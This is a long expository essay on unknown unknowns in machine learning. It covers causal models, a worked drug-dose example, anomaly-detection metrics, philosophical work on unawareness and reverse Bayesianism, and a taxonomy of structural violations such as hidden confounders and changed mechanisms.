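# Unknown unknowns in learned models: hidden confounders, changed mechanisms, new variables and new interactions

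## What a learned model assumes about the world

In machine learning, an unknown unknown is a possibility that a model or its builders never represented, so the model assigns it no probability. For example, a program that recommends drug doses may have learned from hospital records in which no patient took a certain second medicine. If patients start taking that medicine and it changes how they respond, the program will keep making the same recommendations. A model's assumptions can also fail because an unrecorded cause affects two recorded quantities, because the rule linking known quantities changes, or because known factors combine in an unexpected way.

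A learned model is a rule for making predictions. A computer program adjusts the rule's numerical settings, called parameters, until the rule fits a set of recorded cases, called the training data. The rule may be a straight line with a single slope or a neural network with billions of parameters. In either case, the model's assumptions are the conditions that must hold for its predictions to be right, whether or not anyone has written them down or thought of them.

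The list of variables is one such assumption. A variable is any quantity or property that can differ from case to case, such as age, dose or blood pressure, and a prediction can depend only on the variables that the builders included. *Causal Models* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a gas grill. The equations for the grill make the flame depend on the gas level and the igniter but leave out oxygen, which the flame also needs. The equations work in ordinary air because a model in effect holds omitted variables at values that make its equations work. In a sealed room the equations will fail, even though every variable in them still has an ordinary value.

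The builders also rely on the relations in the training data to persist, and on new cases to resemble the old ones. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption: the data a model receives in use come from the same source, with the same frequencies, as its training data. Much theory depends on this assumption. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) recounts that, with enough such data, suitable learning methods provably approach the lowest achievable error. The proofs do not cover data from elsewhere. The paper gives the example of clinics in Thailand, where socio-economic factors affected the accuracy of a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

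### Joint, marginal and conditional distributions

A distribution is an account of how often each value, or each range of values, turns up. Suppose that 100 patients take either a high or a low dose of a drug, with these results:

| | Improved | Did not improve | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High dose | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Low dose | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The four inner cells give the joint distribution, the frequency of every combination of dose and outcome. The totals at the edges give the marginal distributions, which are the distributions of dose alone (half high, half low) and outcome alone (40% improved, 60% did not). A conditional distribution is the distribution of one variable among cases that share a value of the other. Thirty of the 50 high-dose patients improved, so the probability of improvement given a high dose is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Given a low dose, it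 is 0.2.

The marginal distributions do not determine the joint distribution. If 20 patients had improved on the high dose and 20 on the low one, the totals would be the same, but the dose would make no difference. A hospital that checked doses and outcomes separately would see nothing wrong.

### Structural causal models

A joint distribution describes how quantities vary together, but not what makes them vary. For example, Schölkopf and colleagues note that the number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate fairly well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or something else, such as economic development, might affect both. Observations of storks and births alone cannot distinguish these three cases without further assumptions.

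A structural causal model supplies what is missing. It is a list of variables with, for each, a rule that sets its value from its direct causes and random noise:

Vᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ (for "parents") stands for the direct causes of the variable Vᵢ, and Uᵢ is the noise, meaning everything else that affects Vᵢ. The rule fᵢ, together with its noise, is the variable's mechanism. The sign := means that the right side determines the left, and not the reverse. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009), a survey of the framework Pearl developed in the 1990s, explains why an ordinary equation is not enough. If x is the severity of a disease and y is the severity of a symptom, the equation y = βx + u can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as though the symptom caused the disease.

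Mechanisms in such a model are autonomous, meaning that one can change while the others stay the same. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with weather stations. Station altitudes are distributed differently in Austria and Switzerland, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both countries, so what one learns about that mechanism in Austria should also apply in Switzerland. The noise terms must also be independent of one another. If two of them were dependent, a common cause would be missing from the model's variables.

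Researchers usually draw a causal model as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Pearl points out that an arrow only allows for an influence, whose strength must still be estimated from data. The missing arrows are the model's strongest assumptions, because each one rules out any influence.

Knowing the mechanisms lets us distinguish observing a value from setting it. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain. Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to x from outside. To work out its consequences, we delete the mechanism that normally determines X, replace it with the constant x, and leave every other mechanism alone. If somebody sets the grill's flame to low by hand, the meat will cook differently but the gas knob will not move. A randomised drug trial is an intervention in this sense, because a coin flip determines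 who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer influence who does.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) distinguish a probabilistic model, which specifies one joint distribution, from a causal model, which also specifies the distribution that would result from each possible intervention on its variables. A causal model therefore makes many more predictions, but they note that a change in the set of variables itself is not naturally an intervention.

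### A drug dose and a response

Let X be the dose of a drug and Y the patient's response. Both are on a standardised scale, with mean 0 and variance 1. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.) X follows the bell-shaped normal distribution with that mean and variance, N(0,1), so X = 1 is a dose one standard deviation above the average. The response has the mechanism

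Y = 0.6X + e

where e is normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.64, independent of X. Body weight, diet, errors of measurement and whatever else affects the response besides the dose are all in e. The dose contributes 0.6² = 0.36 to the variance of Y and the noise contributes 0.64, which makes 1.

Suppose we train a model by fitting a straight line to 10,000 records of dose and response. The slope is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.8/√10,000 = 0.008, so in 95 out of 100 samples of this size the slope would fall between 0.584 and 0.616. For a patient with X = 1, the model predicts a response of 0.6, and actual responses scatter around that prediction with a standard deviation of 0.8.

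Whether a doctor can use this line to choose doses is a causal question. If the doctor sets the dose to x, written do(X = x), the response is 0.6x + e, which averages 0.6x because the noise e averages zero. Patients who happened to take dose x also average 0.6x, because e is unrelated to who took which dose. The line therefore gives the correct average response to a dose the doctor sets, so the doctor can use it in this case.

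Observation and intervention give different answers when we predict dose from response. The joint distribution is symmetrical in X and Y, so patients with a response of 1 took an average dose of 0.6. But if a doctor raises the response to 1 by some other means, the average dose stays at 0. Because of the same symmetry, the 10,000 records fit equally well with a different hospital, in which X = 0.6Y + noise because doctors prescribe more to patients who respond well anyway. In that hospital, a higher dose would not change the response. Even ten million records would not distinguish the two hospitals, so the causal direction has to be established from outside the data, for instance by a randomised trial.

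### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

An anomaly detector is a procedure for detecting when data are no longer normal. Usually, its builders first fit it to normal data. It then gives each new case a score, and a higher score means stronger evidence that something is wrong. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses this arrangement to compare detectors for systems that learn by trial and error.

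A simple score for the dose model is the gap between the actual and predicted response divided by the noise's standard deviation, |Y − 0.6X|/0.8. A patient with X = 1 and Y = −1.8 scores 3, which about 3 in 1,000 normal patients reach. If the detector used only Y's distance from its own average, the same patient would score 1.8, which about 7 in 100 normal patients reach, so the response is unusual mainly in relation to the dose.

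A detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the first of these detectors raises a false alarm for about 4.6% of normal patients. Raising the threshold to 3 reduces this to 0.3%, but the detector then misses more of the abnormal patients. One detector in the benchmark of Mittag and colleagues sets its threshold to the highest score it gave to a held-out batch of normal data.

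Because the choice of threshold is a compromise, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which covers all thresholds at once. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, describe it as the probability that an abnormal case scores higher than a normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing yields 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score abnormal cases as more normal than the normal ones. Researchers also report the false-alarm rate at a fixed level of detection, commonly 95%. This is the share of normal cases that set off the alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal ones.

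For example, a detector might score five normal cases 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.1, and four abnormal cases 0.7, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.0. The abnormal case has the higher score in 16 of the 20 possible pairs of one normal and one abnormal case, so the AUROC is 0.8. Catching at least 95% of the four abnormal cases means catching all four, which requires a threshold just below 0.7. Three of the five normal cases score above that threshold, so the false-alarm rate is 60%.

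Some papers reverse the second measure. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) measures the share of abnormal cases that pass as normal when the detector accepts 95% of the normal ones. For the nine scores above, this gives 50% instead of 60%. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), studies that cite one another switch between the two versions without saying so. The name "false-alarm rate" fits only the version used by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which normal cases set off the alarm.

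Larger numbers give a better feel for how the two measures relate. Suppose that normal cases have scores with distribution N(0,1), and that abnormal cases have scores with the same bell shape, shifted upwards:

| Shift, in standard deviations | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.92, a detector set to catch 95% of anomalies raises false alarms on more than a third of normal cases. Neither AUROC nor this false-alarm rate accounts for how rare anomalies are. If 10 cases in 10,000 are abnormal, the detector in the bottom row will catch nine or ten of them but also raise nearly 900 false alarms.

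### Noise and epistemic uncertainty

*Beyond a Single Signal* (Ray, 2026) uses the standard terms for two sources of uncertainty in a prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise inherent in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the model's parameters or correct structure.

The dose example has both noise and uncertainty about the slope. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8, and collecting more records won't reduce it unless the hospital starts to measure one of the factors that cause it, such as body weight. More records do reduce the uncertainty about the slope, whose standard error is 0.08 with 100 records, 0.008 with 10,000 and 0.0008 with a million.

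A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models on different random resamples of the records and measure how much their predictions disagree. With 10,000 dose records, the slopes would differ by about 0.008, and so would the predictions at X = 1. At X = 5, far beyond any recorded dose, the predictions would differ by about 0.04, still a small fraction of the noise. Mittag and colleagues advise treating such disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not as a complete measure of abnormality. In the dose example, every model is a straight line in the single variable X, so their agreement is evidence only about the slope of that line. Ray's definition also includes uncertainty about structure, but the figure of 0.008 does not account for a second drug that alters the response, or for the possibility that the response was driving the dose.

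## What "unknown unknown" means, and unknown to whom

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a news briefing on 12 February 2002. Answering a question about the lack of evidence that Iraq had supplied terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, he distinguished known unknowns, the things we know we do not know, from unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". Engineers had used both terms for decades. In 1968 Lieutenant General William Bunker applied them to technical problems in developing complex weapons, and by the following year people in the aerospace industry had shortened "unknown unknowns" to "unk-unks". An example of an unk-unk is the metal fatigue that caused crashes of the de Havilland Comet airliner in the 1950s.

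Economists have an older distinction that is easy to confuse with this one. In 1921 Frank Knight separated risk, where we can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where we cannot. He implied that under uncertainty we still know which events are possible and lack only their probabilities. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each either yellow or black, in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing red is one in three. The chance of drawing black is uncertain in Knight's sense, but we know that black is possible. If the urn also contains a blue ball, and blue has not occurred to us, blue is an unknown unknown.

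### Four uses in machine learning

Many researchers in machine learning use "unknown unknown" to mean an error that a model makes with high confidence. In an example from *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011), a firm uses a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, to keep advertisements off web pages that contain hate speech. If the classifier gives a page a 55% chance of being hate speech, the firm knows that a person should check it, so the page is a known unknown. An unknown unknown is a page of hate speech that the classifier rates as harmless with near certainty. Nobody checks such pages, so the firm may never learn of the error. Checking pages at random would find few of them. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier is right about 95% of pages of each kind, the firm would have to inspect about 20,000 pages to find one that the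 classifier missed.

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) adopt the same definition and explain how such errors can arise. If every dog in the training photographs is black and every cat is white or brown, a classifier can separate them by colour alone. It will then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Because the confidence score gives no warning, someone who knows the right answer has to check the label. Their method groups similar cases and concentrates the checks on groups that have already yielded errors. They point out that if the recorded features don't distinguish the errors from other cases, no method, including theirs, would do better than a blind search.

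Other researchers apply the phrase to inputs, whether or not the model gets them wrong. Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Unknown Unknown Detection in Active Learning*, define unknown unknowns as data points outside the distribution of the known data. Ray uses the phrase both for such points and for structural anomalies that violate the learned model's assumptions, such as a hidden common cause or a changed mechanism.

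Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, exclude the cases that Rajendran and colleagues include. They define unknown unknowns as situations absent from development and testing that change a system's dynamics (the rules by which its state develops over time) without shifting the distribution of its data. The absence of a shift is plausible only for marginal distributions, which describe each variable separately. If a drone starts to respond differently to its controls, the joint distribution of commands and movements will normally change.

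The definitions disagree even about simple cases. If a classifier assigns 99% confidence to each of 10,000 answers on ordinary inputs, and that confidence is accurate, about 100 of the answers will be wrong. These errors are unknown unknowns if the term covers every confident error, but not if it requires an unusual input or a failed assumption.

In the dose model from earlier, Y = 0.6X + e, a dose five standard deviations above average is outside the training distribution, but the prediction is still sound if the same rule holds there. If the drug's effect instead reverses, so that Y = −0.6X + e, doses and responses each keep their old distribution, and the variance of responses is still 1. But for a patient whose dose is two standard deviations above average, the model gives a 93% chance of a better-than-average response, when the true chance is now 7%.

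| Case | Confident error | Input outside the training distribution | Violated structural assumption | Changed dynamics, same marginal distributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier is 99% sure, and wrong 1% of the time | Yes | No | No | No |
| Extreme dose, same rule | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary dose, reversed effect | Yes, for most patients on high doses | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the classifier assigned its errors a probability of 1%. A confident error therefore doesn't prove that anybody failed to represent a possibility. Economists and philosophers have a separate term for that failure.

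### Unawareness

The term for having unknown unknowns is unawareness. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021), following the economist Burkhard Schipper, describes it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. For example, a doctor who wonders whether a drug causes nausea lacks information, while a doctor who has never thought of the question is unaware.

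The standard theory of rational learning, Bayesianism, deals only with missing information. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each, and revises them when evidence arrives:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true. P(E) is the total probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses on the list. A hypothesis that starts with probability 0 stays there, because the rule multiplies by P(H). A hypothesis not on the list has no P(H) to revise. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, observe that in this kind of learning, evidence can eliminate possibilities but never add one.

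For example, suppose that patients stop responding to a drug because a second medicine is blocking it. The hospital considers only two explanations, which it thinks equally likely: the patients are skipping doses, or the batch is weak. If the results have a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the first explanation and 1 in 10,000 under the second, Bayes' rule gives skipped doses a probability of 10/11, or 91%. Both explanations fit badly, but the rule only compares them with each other. The low value of P(E), 0.00055, does not reliably show that the list is incomplete, because any sufficiently detailed record is improbable. It also would not tell the hospital what to add.

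One remedy is to include "something else" on the list from the start, an option philosophers call a catch-all. Critics object that there is no principled way to choose its probability, but de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that this is no reason to reject catch-alls. In her account, becoming aware of the second medicine means dividing "something else" into finer possibilities, so the standard theory needs no repair. Even so, a hospital that reserved 5% for "something else" could not use Bayes' rule to revise that figure, because it would not know how probable any particular result would be if "something else" were true. By including the catch-all, the hospital does acknowledge that its list may be incomplete, which makes the incompleteness itself a known unknown. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover consequences that they cannot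 yet imagine.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Once somebody at the hospital thinks of the second medicine, the staff have to fit it in among their existing beliefs. Karni and Vierø propose that the new possibility should take probability from the old ones in proportion, so that the ratios between the old ones stay the same. If A and B are two old possibilities that exclude each other, and P and P⁺ are the probabilities before and after the discovery, then

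P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

The hospital had assigned a probability of 91% to skipped doses and 9% to a weak batch, a ratio of 10 to 1. If it now gives 45% to the second medicine, it should keep that ratio by giving 50% to skipped doses and 5% to a weak batch. If it later rules out the second medicine, ordinary Bayesian updating will restore the original 91% and 9%, which is why Karni and Vierø call their rule "reverse Bayesianism". The rule does not determine the 45%, and Chakravarty and colleagues show that fixing all the new probabilities requires further assumptions.

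Karni and Vierø build the list of possible states from acts and consequences. Each state assigns one consequence to every act, so two drugs with two possible outcomes each make 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number to 3² = 9. Discovering a third drug instead raises it to 2³ = 8, because each of the original four states splits in two.

People can also discover a link between an act and a consequence that they already knew separately. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realizing that mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. Discovering such a link gives a positive probability to states that previously had a probability of zero, which ordinary updating cannot do.

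Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, objects with a pair of examples. In the first, a guest stays in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. The guest hears singing in the shower and assigns a probability of 0.5 to Bob and 0.5 to the landlord. The guest then realises there may be another tenant. Moving to 0.4 for Bob, 0.4 for the landlord and 0.2 for the other tenant seems reasonable. This keeps the ratio between Bob and the landlord, but raises the probability that the singer is a tenant from 0.5 to 0.6.

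The second example concerns a fair coin. Someone believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so they give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. They then realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. If they keep the ratio between heads and the lion, they might again move to 0.4 for heads, 0.4 for the lion and 0.2 for Stonehenge. But tails would then have a probability of 0.6, though they know the coin is fair. Here only the lion should lose probability.

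The two examples have the same form and the same starting numbers, so the old probabilities are not enough to determine which ratio to keep. Mahtani concludes that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they are not consciously considering, and that these attitudes determine the choice. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers that we should work out how a discovery changes the set of possibilities before asking which ratios to preserve.

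Becoming aware of a new possibility can also be evidence about the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine someone whose partner claims to be working late, and who then sees the partner entering a best friend's house. They suspect an affair until another friend suggests the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair then becomes less likely relative to a warm friendship, although under the rule the ratio of their probabilities should stay the same.

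I think these objections defeat reverse Bayesianism as a general rule, but it remains a reasonable default when the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones.

 

### Unknown to whom

Whether something is an unknown unknown depends on whose list of possibilities we use. The dose model cannot represent a second medicine, even if every pharmacist in the hospital knows that the two drugs interact. Its builders may also know, and may have left the second medicine out because the records had no column for it. For them the omission is a known risk, but the model makes the same predictions as if nobody had thought of it.

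In other cases the builders are unaware too. Attenberg and colleagues mention web pages that express hatred of dwarves, a real but rare kind of hate speech that a classifier's designers could easily overlook. Engineers can also see a failure without being aware of its possible causes. Madala and Do (2021), in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a system that recognises a traffic sign in one video frame but not in the next, and note that the engineers may be unfamiliar with the factors that cause this. Some possibilities have occurred to nobody. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of special relativity, which nineteenth-century physicists had never considered.

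The remedy depends on who is unaware of the problem. Builders who know of a missing variable can measure it or warn the model's users. If only outsiders know, the builders can pay them to look for failures. Attenberg and colleagues paid people up to 50 cents for each web page their classifier misclassified, and paid the most when the classifier had been most confident. For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages were errors, compared with 9% in a standard check that sampled evenly across confidence levels. The classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless in a quarter of the errors people found. If nobody has conceived of the problem, the best hope is to notice that the data look wrong, even if nobody can yet explain why.

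### Do planted anomalies count?

Researchers often make their own anomalies to test anomaly detectors. Ray, for instance, wrote the rule that generates each anomaly in his benchmark, so he knew what was wrong with every test set before he ran a detector on it. It is debatable whether such a benchmark tests unknown unknowns at all.

The argument against planting violations is that authors can plant only what they can imagine. A detector may do well on the kinds of violation its author foresaw and badly on the rest. The author's knowledge can also influence the detector's design, for example the choice of signals to combine or where to set the threshold. Banerjee and Gupta report that published results for time-series detectors often depend on thresholds tuned on the test data and their labels.

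The benchmark is still a valid test even though its author knows what the unknown unknowns are, as long as none of that knowledge reaches the detector. Banerjee and Gupta follow this principle in their own benchmarks, whose training data include conventional anomalies but no unknown unknowns.

The comparison with an exam works for what is unknown to the model but not for what is unknown to its builders, who would have to take the exam themselves. A planted anomaly can show that a detector catches something it has never encountered, but not how often it would catch violations that nobody thought to plant. Those may differ systematically from violations that are easy to imagine and program.

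A benchmark comes closer to the real problem when the people who test a detector are not the people who built it. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public challenge in 2020 whose participants searched an existing collection of photographs for images that classifiers got wrong. The builders might not have known about these failures, although participants could submit only errors that a person would recognise. For structural violations, an outside team could plant anomalies after the builders had fixed the detector and its threshold. Alternatively, the builders could run the finished detector on records from before a real failure whose cause was discovered only later. Nobody involved would have known the cause when the data were recorded, but the builders would have to design the detector without using what people have learned since.

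## What counts as a structural violation

A structural violation is a mismatch between the world and the variables, causal links or mechanisms that a learned model assumes. Anyone who uses the dose model, Y = 0.6X + e, to choose doses assumes that the response depends on the dose through a fixed rule, and that everything else affecting the response is noise unrelated to the dose. If either assumption is false, there is a structural violation.

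A similar idea guided SAIL-ON, a programme that the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023 to develop AI systems that cope with unexpected changes. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) quotes the programme's original announcement, which defined novel situations as those that violate implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the world. (An agent here is any system that chooses actions.)

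A violation does not always harm performance. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, experimented with CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. When they changed the strength of gravity within reasonable limits, an agent that still assumed the old value performed just as well. The agent performed worse when they added a steady sideways force, which it assumed was zero.

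### Four edits to a causal model

Clary (2023), in *Assessing Learned Representations under Open-World Novelty*, studies changes that one can express by replacing some value or set in a causal model of the familiar world. The four kinds of structural violation fit this scheme. Each is an edit that turns the causal model we assumed into the one that holds:

| Kind | Assumed | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
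| Hidden confounder | X = d; Y = 0.6X + e | X = 0.8H + d′; Y = 0.2X + 0.5H + e′ |
| Changed mechanism | Y = 0.6X + e | Y = −0.6X + e |
| New variable | Y = 0.6X + e | Y = 0.6X − 0.9M + e |
| New interaction | Y = 0.6X + 0.2A + e | Y = 0.6X + 0.2A − 0.3XA + e |

The letters d, d′, e and e′ stand for independent noise. In the first row, H is the patient's general health, which the hospital does not record. Doctors give healthier patients higher doses, and healthier patients also respond better whatever the dose, so H influences both recorded variables.

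In the second row, the variables and the arrow from dose to response stay the same, and only the rule is different. *Causal Discovery from Changes* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines a mechanism change as a change in the probabilities of one variable given its direct causes, while the set of direct causes stays the same. Setting the variable to a constant is a special case.

In the third row, M is 1 for patients who take a second medicine and 0 for everyone else. No patient in the training data took the second medicine.

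The model in the last row has two inputs, the dose and the patient's age, A, both on the same standardised scale. The assumed rule adds the effects of dose and age. Under the actual rule, the drug works less well in older patients. For a patient two standard deviations above the average age, the dose has no effect, because 0.6 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.

Ray introduced all four kinds of violation into artificial data using equations much like these, but his interaction does not fit the scheme neatly. He added the product of two variables, neither of which had directly caused the outcome before, to the rule for the outcome. His change therefore adds two causal links as well as an interaction.

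The definition also covers structural violations outside the four kinds. For example, if doctors had always set the dose according to the response, the assumed arrow would point the wrong way, without any extra variable, interaction or change since training.

### Rare cases, estimation errors and shifts in inputs

Some surprises occur even when every assumption holds. Among patients who follow the dose model exactly, about 3 in 1,000 have responses at least three noise standard deviations from the prediction. A structural violation is a property of the process that produces the cases, so a single odd case is weak evidence of a violation. If 200 of the next 10,000 patients were that far off, chance could not plausibly explain it.

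Estimation error is also different from a structural violation, because more records of the same kind will correct it. With only 100 records, the fitted slope could easily come out as 0.5 when the true slope is 0.6. A structural violation remains however many records the hospital collects. For example, a straight line will always misrepresent a curved relation.

The inputs can also shift while the rule stays the same. If the average dose rises by one standard deviation, the average response rises by 0.6, as the line predicts. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, similarly distinguish changes to an environment's dynamics from changes to the distribution of situations in which an agent starts. By contrast, *Why did the distribution change?*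 (2021) defines mechanism changes broadly enough to include covariate shift, because it counts the distribution of a variable with no causes in the model as that variable's mechanism. Whether the shift violates an assumption therefore depends on whether the model describes how common each dose is. A model of the joint distribution of dose and response does, but the dose line does not.

A shift in inputs can also expose an existing violation. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (Rabel, Günther and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a quantity that depends on temperature only above freezing. Suppose the quantity is plant growth, and winter temperatures never rise above freezing. A model trained on winter records will show no effect of temperature on growth, so it will fail in summer. The rule for growth is the same in both seasons, but the model is missing a link that winter data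 could not reveal. The paper therefore defines two causal diagrams for each season. The "descriptive" one contains only the links visible in that season's data, and the "physical" one also includes links that are in the rule but hidden by the season's conditions.

### Mechanistic and measurement anomalies

An odd record may also mean that somebody wrote down the wrong number. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, separate the two possibilities by giving each variable a true value, V*, and a recorded value, V. Normally V* follows from its direct causes and noise, V* := f(PA*, U), and V equals V*. In a mechanistic anomaly, something replaces the true value:

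V* := (1 − s) · f(PA*, U) + s · O

The switch s is 1 in an anomalous case and 0 otherwise, and O is a random value that has nothing to do with the usual causes. In a measurement anomaly, the true value is normal and only the record is wrong:

V := (1 − r) · V* + r · O

Here r is the switch. Of the two anomalies, only the real change affects whatever the variable causes; the recording error does not.

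For example, suppose a record shows a dose of 3, far above the usual range. The response should be about 1.8 if the patient received that dose, and about 0 if a clerk mistyped an ordinary one. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, a response of exactly 0 makes the typing error about ten times as likely as the overdose, while a response of 1.8 makes the overdose about six times as likely as the error.

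An odd response is harder to explain, because nothing in the dose model depends on the response. Suhr and colleagues show that for such a variable the two anomalies can look identical, even with unlimited data. To tell them apart, the hospital would have to record some consequence of the response, such as the length of the patient's stay.

Suhr and colleagues tried their method on 5,000 taxi trips in New York. It classified one trip as a measurement anomaly because the record gave a distance of 9.4 miles for a 12-second ride, with a fare of $2.50 and almost identical start and end points. It also classified two short trips that cost $52 each as mechanistic anomalies. The passengers had paid the flat fare for Kennedy airport, which does not depend on distance or time.

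In both equations, O does not depend on the variable's usual causes, which makes the anomaly a "hard" intervention. A "soft" intervention replaces the rule with another that may still depend on those causes, and *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2024) equates this with changing the mechanism. The reversed drug effect is soft because the response still depends on the dose. Suhr and colleagues chose hard interventions because each type of failure usually occurs too few times to estimate the replacement rule.

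That choice suits isolated failures better than lasting ones. If the drug's effect reverses for every patient, the hospital will soon have enough records to estimate the new slope, and a model that treats the new responses as random replacements would waste that information. Suhr and colleagues also assume that most cases are normal and that there are no hidden confounders. Their definition of a mechanistic anomaly is therefore much narrower than that of a structural violation, although their method tolerated some departures from these assumptions in tests.

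Boult and colleagues use the broader term "faux novelty" for an unfamiliar observation of a familiar world, as when a transmission glitch corrupts the picture of a familiar scene. They call the opposite case, a change in the world that does not affect what the agent observes, "imperceptible novelty".

### Violations present since training

Suppose that general health has influenced both doses and responses since the hospital's first record, as in the first row of the table. Let H have variance 1, and let the noise terms d′ and e′ have variances of 0.36 and 0.55, so that X and Y also have variance 1. Patients who received a dose of 1 were healthier than average, with an average H of 0.8. Their average response was

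0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6

A line fitted to the records has a slope of 0.6, of which the drug accounts for 0.2 and the patients' better health for 0.4. The joint distribution of dose X and response Y is exactly the one that Y = 0.6X + e would produce.

As long as doctors prescribe as before, new patients will resemble the old ones and the model's predictions will be right on average, so there will be no anomaly to find. But if a doctor gives everyone a dose of 1 regardless of their health, the average response will be 0.2, a third of what the model predicts. The model was wrong about the drug's effect from the start, but the error didn't show in its predictions until the prescribing changed.

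Formal definitions of novelty usually don't cover a confounder that was always present. Boult and colleagues define a state of the world as novel if it is sufficiently unlike every state the agent has already experienced. Molineaux and colleagues define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any particular agent has experienced. DARPA's definition does cover such a confounder, because it refers to the agent's assumptions.

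Ray's confounder appears only in his test data, so it begins at deployment and a detector can compare new cases with old ones. A changed mechanism or a new variable also begins at deployment, by definition. An interaction may begin at deployment or may have existed before it. For example, if no patient in the training data took two particular drugs together, their joint effect may always have existed, but the model could only extrapolate it from their separate effects.

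### Are the four kinds really distinct?

Suppose that a car's computer has learned from dry roads how far the car travels before it stops. The distance follows the rule

D = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between tyres and road. With a friction of 0.7, a car at 50 km/h stops in 14 metres. On the first icy day, friction falls to 0.1 and the car needs 98 metres. We could say that the mechanism linking speed to stopping distance has changed. We could also say that the mechanism is the same as ever, and that friction is a new variable which happened to be constant during training. Both descriptions give the same distances.

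The same move works for any changed mechanism. If the rule was f during training and is g afterwards, let C be 0 during training and 1 afterwards, and write

Y := (1 − C) · f(X, e) + C · g(X, e)

This is a single rule that never changes, with an extra variable that was constant during training.

Researchers routinely use extra variables to represent differences between settings. Bareinboim and Pearl study when an experimental result from one population applies to another in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013). They add a "selection variable" pointing to each mechanism that may differ between the populations, and attribute the difference to a "fictitious event". *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) uses one selection variable for who the people in a network are and another for how they are connected.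 *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) pools data from several settings and adds variables that indicate the setting.

Another example is CartPole, whose simulated world Boult and colleagues describe with a list of numbers that includes gravity, normally 9.8, and a sideways force, normally 0. Making gravity stronger or adding a sideways force only changes a value on this list, although the first seems like a changed law and the second like a new factor.

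Conversely, an unobserved variable or a new interaction can be redescribed as a changed mechanism. If the hospital cannot tell who takes the second medicine, it sees only that the same doses now produce a different spread of responses, which is a changed mechanism. An interaction that begins at deployment is already a changed mechanism, since the rule for Y is different. The flat taxi fare was a mechanistic anomaly only because the columns Suhr and colleagues gave their method left out the type of fare. *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* (2022) goes further and holds that, strictly speaking, a mechanism changes only in an agent's model and not in the underlying system.

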